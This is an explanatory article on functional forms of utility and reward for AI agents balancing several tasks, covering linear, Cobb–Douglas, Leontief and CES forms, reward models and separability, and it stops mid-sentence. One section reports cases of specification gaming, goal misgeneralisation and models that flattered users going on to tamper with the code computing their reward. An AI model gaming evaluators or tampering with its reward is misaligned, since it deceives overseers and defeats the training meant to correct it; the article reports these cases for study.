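# Functional Forms of Utility and Reward for AI Agents That Trade Off Several Tasks or Goods

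## What a utility or reward function says about trade-offs

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent could bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose, and AI researchers use them to describe what an artificial agent aims at. Many AI agents are trained with a similar function, called a reward function, whose output the agent learns to maximize. If an agent pursues a single good, the function only needs to rank more of it above less. If the agent pursues several goods, the function also determines how much of one is worth giving up for more of another, and its mathematical form (such as a sum, a product or a minimum) determines how that trade-off varies with the amounts of each.

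Take an agent with ten hours of computing time and two tasks on the same piece of software, fixing bugs and writing documentation. In an hour it can fix four bugs or write two pages. Suppose it splits the time evenly and ends with 20 fixed bugs and 10 pages. One more page would have cost it two bugs. If the agent would gladly have given up three bugs for that page, it should have spent longer writing; if it would have given up only one, it should have spent longer on bugs. So the even split makes sense only if the agent, at 20 bugs and 10 pages, values a page at about two bugs. That figure may appear nowhere in its code. (Had it spent all ten hours on bugs, an observer would learn only an upper limit, that the first page was worth no more than two bugs to it.)

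An agent that trades tasks at inconsistent rates can lose on one task without gaining on another. Suppose it starts with 20 bugs and 10 pages, gives up three bugs to gain a page, and then gives up that page to gain one bug. It now has 18 bugs and 10 pages. *Utility function*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, cites theorems showing more generally that if no utility function fits an agent's behaviour, the agent is following a strategy that some other available strategy dominates.

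### Goods, bundles and rates of exchange

In economics, a good is anything an agent would like more of. CORE Econ's *Unit 3 Doing the best you can*, a chapter of an online textbook, counts free time and clean air as goods, along with things people can buy. For an AI agent, a good can also be progress on a task or a score on one quality of an answer. A bundle is a list of amounts, one for each good, such as 20 bugs and 10 pages. An agent's preferences rank bundles, so for any two, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A utility function $u$ represents those preferences if $u(a) > u(b)$ exactly when the agent prefers $a$ to $b$. Roughly speaking, the economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that such a function exists whenever the ranking covers every pair and has no cycles or sudden jumps.

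CORE Econ works through the example of Karim, who cares about free time and spending money. If we repeatedly ask him how much spending he would give up for one more hour of free time, his answers identify a set of bundles he likes equally well.

| Free time (hours a day) | Consumption (€) | What he would give up for the next hour (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 540 | 94 |
| 16 | 446 | 70 |
| 17 | 376 | 53 |
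| 18 | 323 | 41 |
| 19 | 282 | 32 |
| 20 | 250 | |

A line through these bundles is an indifference curve. The last column is Karim's marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good he would give up for a little more of the other while staying equally satisfied. It falls from 94 to 32 because each bundle gives him more free time and less money than the one before. This decline is an assumption about typical preferences and isn't required by the definition of utility.

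The rate follows from the utility function by a short piece of calculus. Along an indifference curve utility does not change, so for small changes $dx$ and $dy$ in the two goods

$$0 = \frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\,dx + \frac{\partial u}{\partial y}\,dy, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad -\frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{\partial u/\partial x}{\partial u/\partial y}.$$

The marginal rate of substitution is the ratio of two goods' marginal utilities, where a marginal utility is the extra utility from a little more of one good. An agent choosing freely along a budget picks the point where this ratio equals the rate at which it can exchange one good for the other. In CORE Econ's example, Karim can earn €30 an hour and chooses 17 hours of free time and €210 a day, the point at which an hour of free time is worth €30 to him. The theory describes what people choose but doesn't specify how they arrive at the choice,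 and CORE Econ acknowledges that billions of people arrange their working lives without ever having heard of marginal rates of substitution.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility function is ordinal when only its ranking of bundles has meaning. Any strictly increasing transformation of the function preserves that ranking. Lecture notes from Ohio State University compare the functions $x^{1/2}y^{1/2}$ and $x^2y^2$. Let $x$ be pages and $y$ bugs. At 10 pages and 20 bugs, the first function gives about 14 and the second gives 40,000. The marginal utility of a page is about 0.7 under the first and 8,000 under the second. But the second function is the first raised to the fourth power, so they rank every pair of bundles alike. Both also give a rate of exchange of $y/x$, which here is two bugs for a page.

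Ordinal utility is enough for choices when outcomes are certain. Macmillan's *Mapping the Utility Function*, from an economics textbook, labels a consumer's indifference curves with amounts of utility, then explains that the labels are unnecessary because only the order of the curves affects what she buys.

Choosing between gambles requires more than the order of the utilities. In Arbital's example, an agent assigns utility 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate, and it ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. A coin flip between chocolate and nothing has expected utility 4, so the agent takes a certain vanilla instead. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70%, the gamble is worth 5.6 and the agent takes it. Squaring the three utilities gives 0, 25 and 64. The flavours stay in the same order, but the coin flip is now worth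 32 against 25 for vanilla, so the agent chooses the coin flip. Only rescaling by a positive number and shifting by a constant, $u \to au + b$ with $a > 0$, are guaranteed to leave every choice among gambles unchanged. Utility that is fixed up to these changes is called cardinal. It makes the relative sizes of utility differences meaningful, so with the original utilities we can say that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla.

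There is an old dispute over whether those distances mean anything when no risk is involved. Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility* that the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept", and that the statistician Leonard Savage warned readers against confusing the utility that governs gambles with the older idea of utility in riskless situations. In practice, someone building an AI agent needs only the order of the utilities if the agent picks among sure outcomes. The distances matter once the agent faces chance or anyone adds or averages the numbers.

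### Reward, policy and return

Reinforcement learning does both. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic loop: at each step the agent observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ scores that step. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on,

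$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Murphy notes that this is a case of maximising expected utility, with the return in the place of utility.

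The sizes of rewards therefore matter both when we average over chance and when we add over time. Without discounting, two steps that earn 3 and 3 have a higher total than two steps that earn 5 and 0. Squaring each reward reverses this, giving the first pair 18 and the second 25, although the individual rewards keep the same order. A designer who gives the software agent 1 point for each bug and 2 for each page sets the exchange rate at two bugs per page for every bundle, perhaps without intending to.

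Some designers give the agent a list of rewards, one for each good. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a list gives only a partial order. A policy that yields 20 bugs and 10 pages cannot be ranked against one that yields 36 bugs and 2 pages until someone supplies a function that combines the two numbers into one. They treat that function as the user's utility and the rewards as a record of events in the environment. They argue that an engineer can often easily say which events should count, but that getting the relative sizes of the rewards right is much harder. In language-model training, the formula that combines several scores into a single reward has various names, including the general term "aggregation rule".

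No environment gives a language model points for a good answer, so developers often learn the reward from comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a procedure with three stages. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect people's judgments of which of two answers is better and train a reward model on those judgments, and finally use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Its training relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as $$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 +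 e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}.$$ If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred; a lead of 1 point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 points to about 88%. Training adjusts $r$ to make people's actual judgments as probable as possible, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In the reinforcement learning stage, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action and the language model is the policy. Developers maximise the expected score minus a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those of the starting model, because a model that drifts too far tends to find answers that exploit flaws in $r$.

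### Intended utility, training reward and revealed utility

An AI system's "utility function" can mean the ranking of outcomes that the designer wants the system to act on (the intended utility), the signal that training maximises (the training reward), or the function that best describes what the finished system chooses (the revealed utility). These can imply different trade-offs. The designer of the software agent might want working fixes and pages that users can follow, and value one such page as much as two fixes. The reward she writes counts closed bug reports and pages of any quality, because a program can count those. The trained agent might then write ten pages on every project and stop, however much reward another page would bring, because no project in training called for more.

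The first gap, between what the designer wants and what the function rewards, is common. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model, and still calls its score a proxy for answer quality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case in which a proxy failed. Feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward misspecification.

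A system can also learn a goal other than the reward it trained on. In another experiment from the same report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. The reward was correct, but on the training levels an agent heading for the coin and an agent heading for the spot would have behaved identically and earned the same reward. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this goal misgeneralisation and notes that the two failures can combine, as when models rewarded in training for flattering users occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward.

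Revealed utility needs careful interpretation because an outside observer infers it from the agent's choices. Arbital notes that the ice-cream agent could value chocolate at 8.1 instead of 8 and make the same three choices, and that the agent might not represent any utility function internally. If an agent's choices form a cycle, no utility function fits them exactly, and the best-fitting one depends on how the analyst counts errors.

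### What the functional form assumes

The coin experiment depended on a comparison that never came up in training. Every utility or reward function has the same problem, since it covers all possible bundles but is based on evidence about only a few. For example, the earlier agent chose 20 bugs and 10 pages. If $b$ is the number of bugs and $p$ the number of pages, the sum $b + 2p$ and the product $b \times p$ both fit that choice, and both make a page worth two bugs at that point. Spending nine hours on bugs and one on documentation would instead yield 36 bugs and 2 pages. Under the sum, this bundle scores 40, the same as the even split, and a page is still worth two bugs. Under the product, it scores 72 against the even split's 200, and a page is worth 18 bugs at the margin. Nobody asked the agent about this bundle, so its score and exchange rate come from whoever chose the sum or the product.

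A functional form is an assumption about how outcomes compare when nobody has compared them directly. People accept such assumptions because there are usually too many outcomes to rank one by one. Ten features with five levels each, for example, give nearly ten million possible outcomes. If utility is a sum with one term for each feature, about forty numbers determine the whole ranking, namely a weight for each feature and a few values for its middle levels. But as the *Factored Utility* section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains, an improvement in one feature must then be worth the same whatever the others are. This is false for an agent that books travel. A flight is worth little, possibly less than nothing, without a hotel at the destination, and much more with one, so a sum of separate values for flight and hotel can't represent the preference.

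Reward models also generalize from a limited set of judgments, but on a larger scale. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward is a weighted sum of several thousand features that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer. Once developers have fitted the weights to a finite set of human judgments, the reward model can score any answer to any prompt, including answers that the language model will train on but no annotator saw.

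## The standard forms and how each divides an agent's effort

The sum and the product, which both fitted the software agent's choice, are two standard forms of utility in economics. A third takes the minimum of the amounts. A more general form, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES), includes all three as special or limiting cases. The forms differ in how readily a gain in one good makes up for a loss in another, which affects how an agent divides its time.

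An agent has 12 hours to divide between two tasks. A unit of task A takes 1 hour and a unit of task B takes 2, so if the agent completes $a$ units of A and $b$ units of B, its time budget is $a + 2b = 12$. Each additional unit of B means two fewer units of A. The two tasks have equal weight, and fractions of a unit count.

### Linear, Cobb–Douglas and Leontief utility

Linear utility is a weighted sum, here $u = \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 b$. The agent would give up one unit of A for one unit of B however much of each it has, so its marginal rate of substitution is always 1 and its indifference curves are parallel straight lines. A unit of A takes one hour and a unit of B takes two, so each of the 12 hours adds ½ to utility if the agent spends it on A and ¼ if it spends it on B. The agent therefore completes 12 units of A and none of B.

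Cobb–Douglas utility, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, is a weighted product, $u = a^{1/2}b^{1/2}$. Its marginal rate of substitution, measured as the amount of A the agent would give up for a little more B, is

$$\frac{\partial u/\partial b}{\partial u/\partial a} = \frac{\tfrac12 a^{1/2}b^{-1/2}}{\tfrac12 a^{-1/2}b^{1/2}} = \frac{a}{b}.$$

The best bundle is the one where this rate equals two units of A per unit of B, because a unit of B takes as long as two units of A. So $a = 2b$, the budget becomes $4b = 12$, and the agent completes 6 units of A and 3 of B, spending six hours on each task. With Cobb–Douglas utility, each good's share of the budget equals its weight however long a unit takes, so if B took 4 hours a unit, the agent would still spend six hours on it and complete 1.5 units. The indifference curves are hyperbolas that approach the axes without touching them, so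 doubling A makes up for halving B, but no amount of A makes up for having no B.

Leontief utility, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, is the minimum, $u = \min(a, b)$. Extra units of one task add nothing without matching units of the other. The indifference curves are right angles with their corners at $a = b$. The marginal rate of substitution has no single value at a corner, so we can't use it to find the best split. But if the agent finished with more A than B, it could have raised the minimum by moving some time from A to B, and vice versa. So it must finish with equal amounts, which makes the budget $3b = 12$, and the agent completes 4 units of each.

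### The CES family

CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces the form to a 1961 paper on labour and capital by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. As a utility function for two goods it is

$$u = \left(w_A a^{\rho} + w_B b^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho \le 1,\ \rho \ne 0,$$

where the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ sum to 1. When we differentiate with respect to each good, both results contain the same power of the bracket, which cancels in the ratio. The marginal rate of substitution is therefore

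$$\frac{\partial u/\partial b}{\partial u/\partial a} = \frac{w_B}{w_A}\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1-\rho}.$$

The exponent $1-\rho$ controls how fast the rate at which the agent would trade A for B changes as a bundle becomes lopsided. With 8 units of A, 2 of B, and equal weights, the agent would give up A at a marginal rate of 2 units per unit of B if $\rho = \tfrac12$, and 16 if $\rho = -1$.

Let $c$ be the cost of a unit of B in units of A. Setting the marginal rate equal to $c$ and solving for the ratio of the goods gives

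$$\frac{a}{b} = \left(\frac{w_A}{w_B}\,c\right)^{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

If B becomes 1% more expensive relative to A, the ratio of A to B rises by about $\sigma$%. This percentage response, the elasticity of substitution, is the same at every bundle in this family. According to Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* (2015), Arrow and his co-authors also proved that among homogeneous functions (those where multiplying every input by $t$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $t$), only the CES and Cobb–Douglas forms have the same constant elasticity between every pair of inputs.

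With $\rho = -1$, the elasticity is ½. Equal weights and $c = 2$ then give $a/b = \sqrt2$, so the 12 hours satisfy $(\sqrt2 + 2)\,b = 12$, and the agent completes about 4.97 units of A and 3.51 of B. (If only whole units counted, it would be indifferent between 6 units of A with 3 of B and 4 units of each.) It spends just over seven hours on B, although each unit of B takes twice as long as a unit of A. When the elasticity is below 1, an agent gives more time to a task as the time per unit rises, because it is reluctant to let the amount completed fall. When the elasticity is above 1, it gives less time to that task. At $\rho = \tfrac12$, the elasticity is 2, and the agent completes 8 units of A and 2 of B, spending only four hours on B.

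Setting $\rho = 1$ in the formula gives the linear form at once. We can't set $\rho = 0$, because of the exponent $1/\rho$, but Bergstrom finds the limit by taking logarithms:

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\ln u = \lim_{\rho\to0}\frac{\ln\left(w_A a^\rho + w_B b^\rho\right)}{\rho} = w_A\ln a + w_B\ln b.$$

Since the weights sum to 1, the top and bottom of the fraction both go to zero, and L'Hôpital's rule lets us replace each with its derivative. Taking exponentials gives $a^{w_A}b^{w_B}$, which is Cobb–Douglas utility. For the other limit, suppose $b$ is the smaller amount and take it outside the bracket:

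$$u = b\left(w_B + w_A\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

As $\rho$ goes to $-\infty$, the term $(a/b)^\rho$ and the outer exponent both go to zero, so the bracketed factor goes to 1 and $u$ goes to $b$, the minimum. With equal weights, a bundle of 8 and 2 scores 5 under the linear form, 4 under Cobb–Douglas, 3.2 at $\rho = -1$, 2.14 at $\rho = -10$ and 2 under the minimum. A bundle of 4 and 4 scores 4 under all of them.

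| Form | ρ | σ | A given up for a little more B | Indifference curves | Units of A and B in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | infinite | 1 | straight lines | 12 and 0 |
| CES | ½ | 2 | $(a/b)^{1/2}$ | curves that touch the axes | 8 and 2 |
| Cobb–Douglas | → 0 | 1 | $a/b$ | hyperbolas | 6 and 3 |
| CES | −1 | ½ | $(a/b)^2$ | tighter curves that stay clear of the axes | 4.97 and 3.51 |
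| Leontief | → −∞ | 0 | undefined at the corner | right angles | 4 and 4 |

The weights disappear in the last limit, as *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) notes. So a designer who wants two units of A for every unit of B has to put that proportion inside the minimum, as in $\min(a/2,\, b)$. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) defines Leontief utility with such coefficients and describes it as the limit of CES. This is exactly true only if the coefficients also go inside the powers in the CES formula.

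When $\rho$ is zero or negative, an agent with none of one good has zero utility however much it has of the other. If the agent loses access to something task B requires and can't do B at all, then under the Cobb–Douglas form 12 units of A give it zero utility, so it has no reason to work on A either. At $\rho = \tfrac12$, 12 units of A alone still give a utility of 3, compared with 4.5 for the best mix of the two tasks.

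The same property can be useful when every task is possible. *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues, 2024) uses these functions to combine several objectives, such as the return, risk and sustainability of an investment portfolio. It measures each objective as an improvement on a reference level. Cobb–Douglas, Leontief and negative-$\rho$ CES functions are zero when any improvement is zero and positive when every improvement is positive. The best solution therefore improves on every reference level, and if the search starts from a point that does so, the algorithm doesn't need to enforce those levels separately.

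### What happens when costs change

If B took 1.8 hours a unit instead of 2, the linear agent would still complete 12 units of A, while the Cobb–Douglas agent would complete 3.33 units of B instead of 3. The linear agent changes its allocation only when B takes less than 1 hour a unit, because at 1 hour the two tasks yield equal value per hour.

| Form | B takes 2 hours | B takes 1.01 hours | B takes 0.99 hours |
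|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12 and 0 | 12 and 0 | 0 and 12.12 |
| Cobb–Douglas | 6 and 3 | 6 and 5.94 | 6 and 6.06 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 4.97 and 3.51 | 5.99 and 5.96 | 6.02 and 6.05 |
| Leontief | 4 and 4 | 5.97 and 5.97 | 6.03 and 6.03 |

A 2% fall in B's cost moves all of the linear agent's time from A to B, but hardly changes how the other agents divide theirs. Macmillan's *Using Indifference Curves* explains the jump with a shopper who regards two kinds of cookie as perfect substitutes. Her marginal rate of substitution doesn't depend on what is already in her basket, so if switching one cookie is worthwhile, switching all of them is. When the relative price equals that rate, she is equally happy with any mix that uses her whole budget. *Demand for a Perfect Substitute* gives the example of a driver with $24 who sees no difference between BP and Exxon petrol. When Exxon costs $2 a unit,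 the driver buys no BP if it costs $3, any amount up to 12 units if it costs $2, and 24 units if it costs $1.

Under the curved forms, each hour the agent moves to B makes further units of B less valuable relative to A, so it stops moving time when its marginal rate of substitution matches the new cost. The agent responds more sharply to cost changes as $\rho$ approaches 1. With $\rho = 0.9$, it works on B for less than a minute and a half when B takes 2 hours a unit, but its time on B rises only from 5.73 to 6.27 hours when the cost falls from 1.01 to 0.99 hours a unit.

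Small changes in the weights can cause the same jump. At 1 point a bug and 2 points a page, every way of dividing the software agent's ten hours scored 40. At 2.01 points a page, the agent writes 20 pages and fixes no bugs, while at 1.99 it fixes 40 bugs and writes no pages. The choice barely affects the reward, since at 2.01 points a page, 20 pages earn 40.2 points and 40 bugs earn 40. But if the designer values something closer to the product of the two amounts, the even split was worth 200 and either extreme is worth zero.

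The jump depends on every unit of a task taking the same amount of time. If each further unit of A took longer than the last, a linear agent might also divide its time, switching to B once an hour on B was worth as much as another hour on A. So an agent that does some of everything could have linear utility and face diminishing returns to its time.

Even when costs are constant, the bundle of 6 and 3 is optimal under several forms, as the software agent's even split was. It is the best choice under Cobb–Douglas utility with equal weights, under CES utility with $\rho = -1$ and weights of ⅔ on A and ⅓ on B, and under $\min(a/2,\, b)$. It is also among the best choices under linear utility if B has twice the weight of A. Lampariello and colleagues prove a general version of this result for convex problems. Roughly, for any efficient outcome, meaning one where no objective can improve without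 another getting worse, each of these forms has weights that make the outcome optimal.

To learn more, an observer has to see what the agent does when costs change. If the cost of B doubles and the ratio of A to B rises from 1 to $\sqrt2$, the elasticity is ½, because $2^{1/2} = \sqrt2$. Balcan and colleagues study an observer who can set the prices and the budget and watch what a buyer purchases. For CES buyers, the number of observations needed to recover the utility function doesn't grow with the number of goods. Their method for linear buyers needs more observations as goods are added. This makes sense, since most of a linear buyer's purchases show only which goods offered the best value at those prices.

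When a designer gives two scores equal weight, the division of effort also depends on how each score is scaled, unless the form is Cobb–Douglas. Suppose we count B in half-units, each of which takes 1 hour, and keep the weights equal. The Cobb–Douglas agent still spends six hours on each task. The agent with $\rho = -1$ now does the same, completing 6 units of A and 3 full units of B instead of 4.97 and 3.51. The linear agent, which previously ignored B, is now indifferent to how it divides its time.

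### Constant relative risk aversion

The same powers appear in a standard curve for a single good. Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, defines it as

$$U(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\rho} & \text{if } \rho > 0\\ \ln x & \text{if } \rho = 0\\ -x^{\rho} & \text{if } \rho < 0.\end{cases}$$

The minus sign in the last line keeps the function increasing. Economists measure aversion to proportional risks by $-xU''(x)/U'(x)$. For this curve, that equals $1-\rho$ at every $x$, so they call it the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) curve. An agent offered an even chance of 10 or 50 more years of life values the gamble as much as 30 certain years if $\rho = 1$, 22.4 if $\rho = 0$, and 16.7 if $\rho = -1$. Scaling both outcomes by any positive factor scales the equivalent number of certain years by the same factor.

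Wakker warns that researchers often forget the negative powers. In his example, a person values three gambles between 10 and 50 years as equal to 29, 19 and 13.5 years for certain. If a researcher tries only positive powers, the fit keeps improving as the power shrinks towards zero, but the sum of squared errors never falls below about 33. With a power of −0.52, the sum is 0.01. Allowing only positive $\rho$ when fitting CES utility to an agent's choices would be a similar mistake, because it excludes everything between Cobb–Douglas and the minimum.

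Now add up one such curve for each good, with the same $\rho$:

$$V(a,b) = w_A U(a) + w_B U(b).$$

If $\rho$ is positive, $V$ is the bracket in the CES formula, and CES utility is $V^{1/\rho}$. If $\rho$ is negative, $V$ is minus the bracket, and CES utility is $(-V)^{1/\rho}$. If $\rho$ is zero, $V$ is the logarithm of Cobb–Douglas utility. In each case, utility is an increasing function of $V$, so maximizing either leads to the same choices when outcomes are certain, but the choices can differ over gambles. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent completes 1 unit of each task or 4 of each. With $\rho = -1$, an agent maximizing expected CES utility is indifferent between the flip and a certain 2.5 units of each task, while an agent maximizing the expected sum of curves, $V$, is indifferent between the flip and a certain 1.6 units of each.

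A sum of this kind assumes that each good contributes separately. Because of the power curve, it also assumes that multiplying two bundles by the same factor never changes which is better. *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability* (Fine, 2019) recounts how, in 1970, the economist Anthony Atkinson used these two assumptions to derive power and logarithmic curves for measuring inequality.

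Near zero the curves behave in extreme ways. In Wakker's example, an agent with $\rho = -1$ prefers a certain $2 to an even chance of $1 or any other sum, however large. The arithmetic is the same for two equally weighted goods, so this agent prefers 2 units of each task to 1 unit of A and a million units of B. The choice of zero point therefore matters. If the Cobb–Douglas agent has already finished one unit of B and we count that unit, the agent spends its 12 hours on 7 units of A and 2.5 more of B, instead of 6 and 3. Some economists move the zero point deliberately, as in Stone–Geary utility, which counts only the amount of each good above a minimum level.

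### Power means

Welfare economists use the CES formula to combine the utilities of different people into one measure of how well off a group is. There it is usually called a power mean, with $p$ in place of $\rho$. Pardeshi and colleagues define it for utilities $u_1, \dots, u_d$ and weights that sum to 1 as

$$M_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

with the weighted product in place of this formula at $p = 0$. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) lists "generalized mean" and "Hölder mean" as other names for it. The certain equivalents of the life-years gamble were power means too, with probabilities as the weights. The values 30, 22.4 and 16.7 are the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of 10 and 50.

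With equal weights, $p = 1$ gives the average of people's utilities, which ranks outcomes as utilitarian welfare does. Setting $p = 0$ gives Nash welfare, which is based on the product of utilities, and the limit $p \to -\infty$ gives egalitarian welfare, the utility of the worst-off person. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) links egalitarian welfare to the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. Pardeshi and colleagues compare two policies for two people, one giving utilities of 3 and 0 and the other giving each person 1. The first has higher utilitarian welfare. The second has higher egalitarian welfare, and also higher Nash welfare because the first policy's product is zero.

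When $p$ is above 1, an uneven distribution scores higher than an even one with the same total, and as $p \to \infty$ only the largest utility counts. AI researchers have also used power means to combine training rewards, replacing different people's utilities with scores on different qualities of an answer.

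## Separability: when each good can be valued on its own

Every form in the CES family except the minimum is a sum with one term for each good, or becomes one after an increasing transformation such as taking logarithms. An agent with such a utility function can therefore decide how many bugs a page is worth without checking how much it has of any other good. Economists call such preferences separable. Separability is a property of an agent's choices, and between the 1940s and the 1960s they worked out which functional forms it implies.

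### Weak and strong separability

Suppose a coding agent cares about the share $r$ of its program that runs, the number of tests $t$ and the pages of documentation $p$, with utility

$$u = 10r + 3rt + p.$$

One more test is worth three pages when the whole program runs, but 0.3 pages when only a tenth of it runs. So the agent prefers two tests and no pages to four pages and no tests in the first case, and the reverse in the second.

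A group of goods is separable if the agent's ranking of different amounts of those goods does not depend on the amounts of the other goods. Tests and pages are not separable here, because their ranking depends on $r$. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives the example of a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle when she has ten gallons of petrol, but would presumably prefer the bicycle if she had none.

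Bergstrom proves that a group $M$ is separable exactly when we can write utility as

$$u(x) = U\big(f(x_M),\, x_{\text{rest}}\big),$$

where $U$ increases with $f$. To construct $f$, fix the other goods at any convenient level and take the utility of the group's goods there. Separability guarantees that another level would have given the same ranking. The function $f$ then acts as a single composite good. For the coding agent, running code and tests form a separable group with $f = 10r + 3rt$, since pages never affect how it ranks combinations of those two.

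If utility is smooth and increasing, there is also a derivative test, which goes back to the economists Sono and Leontief. For any two goods $i$ and $j$ in the group and any good $k$ outside it,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_k}\left(\frac{\partial u/\partial x_i}{\partial u/\partial x_j}\right) = 0.$$

A group of goods is separable when the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods in it doesn't depend on the amounts of goods outside it. The rate between tests and pages is $3r$, which changes with $r$, so tests and pages don't form a separable group. Running code and tests do, because the rate between them is $(10 + 3t)/3r$, which doesn't contain $p$.

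When all the goods are divided into groups, preferences are weakly separable if each group is separable, and strongly separable if every combination of groups is separable too. Weak separability requires very little when each group is a single good. *Homotheticity and Separability* (2023), a chapter of the lecture notes *Microeconomics of Competitive Markets*, points out that any agent that always wants more of every good has weakly separable preferences in this case.

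Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, use an example to show that strong separability requires much more than always preferring more of each good. An examiner ranks students by their marks in mathematics, physics and languages, and a higher mark in any subject always helps. If two students both have 40 in mathematics, she prefers the one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages to the one with 60 in physics and 90 in languages. If both have 80 in mathematics, she has the opposite preference. This is sensible, because a student who is weak in one science needs the other, while a student who is already good at mathematics gains more from languages. But no sum of three functions, one for each subject, can represent her ranking.

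### Debreu's theorem

An additive utility function makes every group separable, because goods that two bundles have in common add the same number to both totals. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, is the classic source for the converse. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves a slightly more general version. It assumes that the amounts of each good form a connected set, such as all the numbers from 0 to 10, that the agent ranks every combination of amounts, and that at least three goods matter to it. Then a continuous utility function of the form

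$$u(x) = v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \cdots + v_n(x_n)$$

exists if and only if the preferences meet two conditions. As for any continuous utility function, they must cover every pair of bundles and have no cycles or sudden jumps (the absence of jumps is called continuity). They must also be independent of common amounts, so that if two bundles contain the same amount of a good, replacing that amount in both bundles with any other leaves their ranking unchanged. Repeating the replacement for one shared good after another shows that every group of goods is separable.

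Pitis (2023) notes in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that machine-learning papers occasionally cite axioms of this type when they combine several objectives. In such cases, the background assumptions are worth checking. Many of an AI agent's goods come in steps (a test either passes or fails), so their amounts don't form a connected set. Gonzales points out that the standard theorems exclude discrete goods, and gives an example in which independence doesn't guarantee an additive utility function because only two of the goods vary freely enough. Wakker explains that for a finite set of bundles, the exact conditions for an additive utility function form an infinite sequence, which nobody can test directly. The agent must also be able to rank every combination of goods, but some combinations may be impossible, such as a program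 that passes all its tests but doesn't run.

Leontief utility fails the independence condition. Under $\min(a, b, c)$, an agent with one unit of C is indifferent between having one unit each of A and B and having five of each. With ten units of C, it strictly prefers five of each. Cobb–Douglas utility has the same problem when the amount of some good is zero, so its additive form, a sum of logarithms, requires positive amounts.

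The additive form is nearly unique. Bergstrom's proof takes two smooth additive functions, $U = \sum u_i$ and $V = \sum v_i$, that represent the same preferences. Since they rank bundles alike, $V = F(U)$ for some increasing $F$. Differentiating with respect to $x_i$ and then a different good $x_j$ gives

$$0 = F''(U)\, u_i'(x_i)\, u_j'(x_j).$$

The left side is zero because $V$ is a sum. The marginal utilities are positive, so $F''$ is zero and $V = aU + b$. A designer can therefore add a constant to any good's function, or multiply all the functions by the same positive factor, but can't rescale one good's function alone.

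An additive utility function gives utility differences a meaning even without risk. The step from 5 to 10 pages is as large as the step from 10 to 20 if the same change in bugs offsets each. This meaning depends on choosing the additive form, though, and the additive scale need not be the one whose expected value ranks lotteries. The two scales match only if preferences over lotteries meet a further condition.

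### Why two goods need a further condition

With only two goods, the separable groups are the single goods, and any increasing utility function makes those separable. Independence then has almost no content, and it doesn't guarantee a sum. Bergstrom's example is $u = a + b + ab^2$, which gives these utilities:

| | $b = 0$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$ | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| $a = 3$ | 3 | 7 | 17 |
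| $a = 8$ | 8 | 17 | 42 |

The agent is indifferent between the bundles (1, 1) and (3, 0), which both score 3, and between (3, 2) and (8, 1), which both score 17. If some sum $v_A(a) + v_B(b)$ represented these preferences, then

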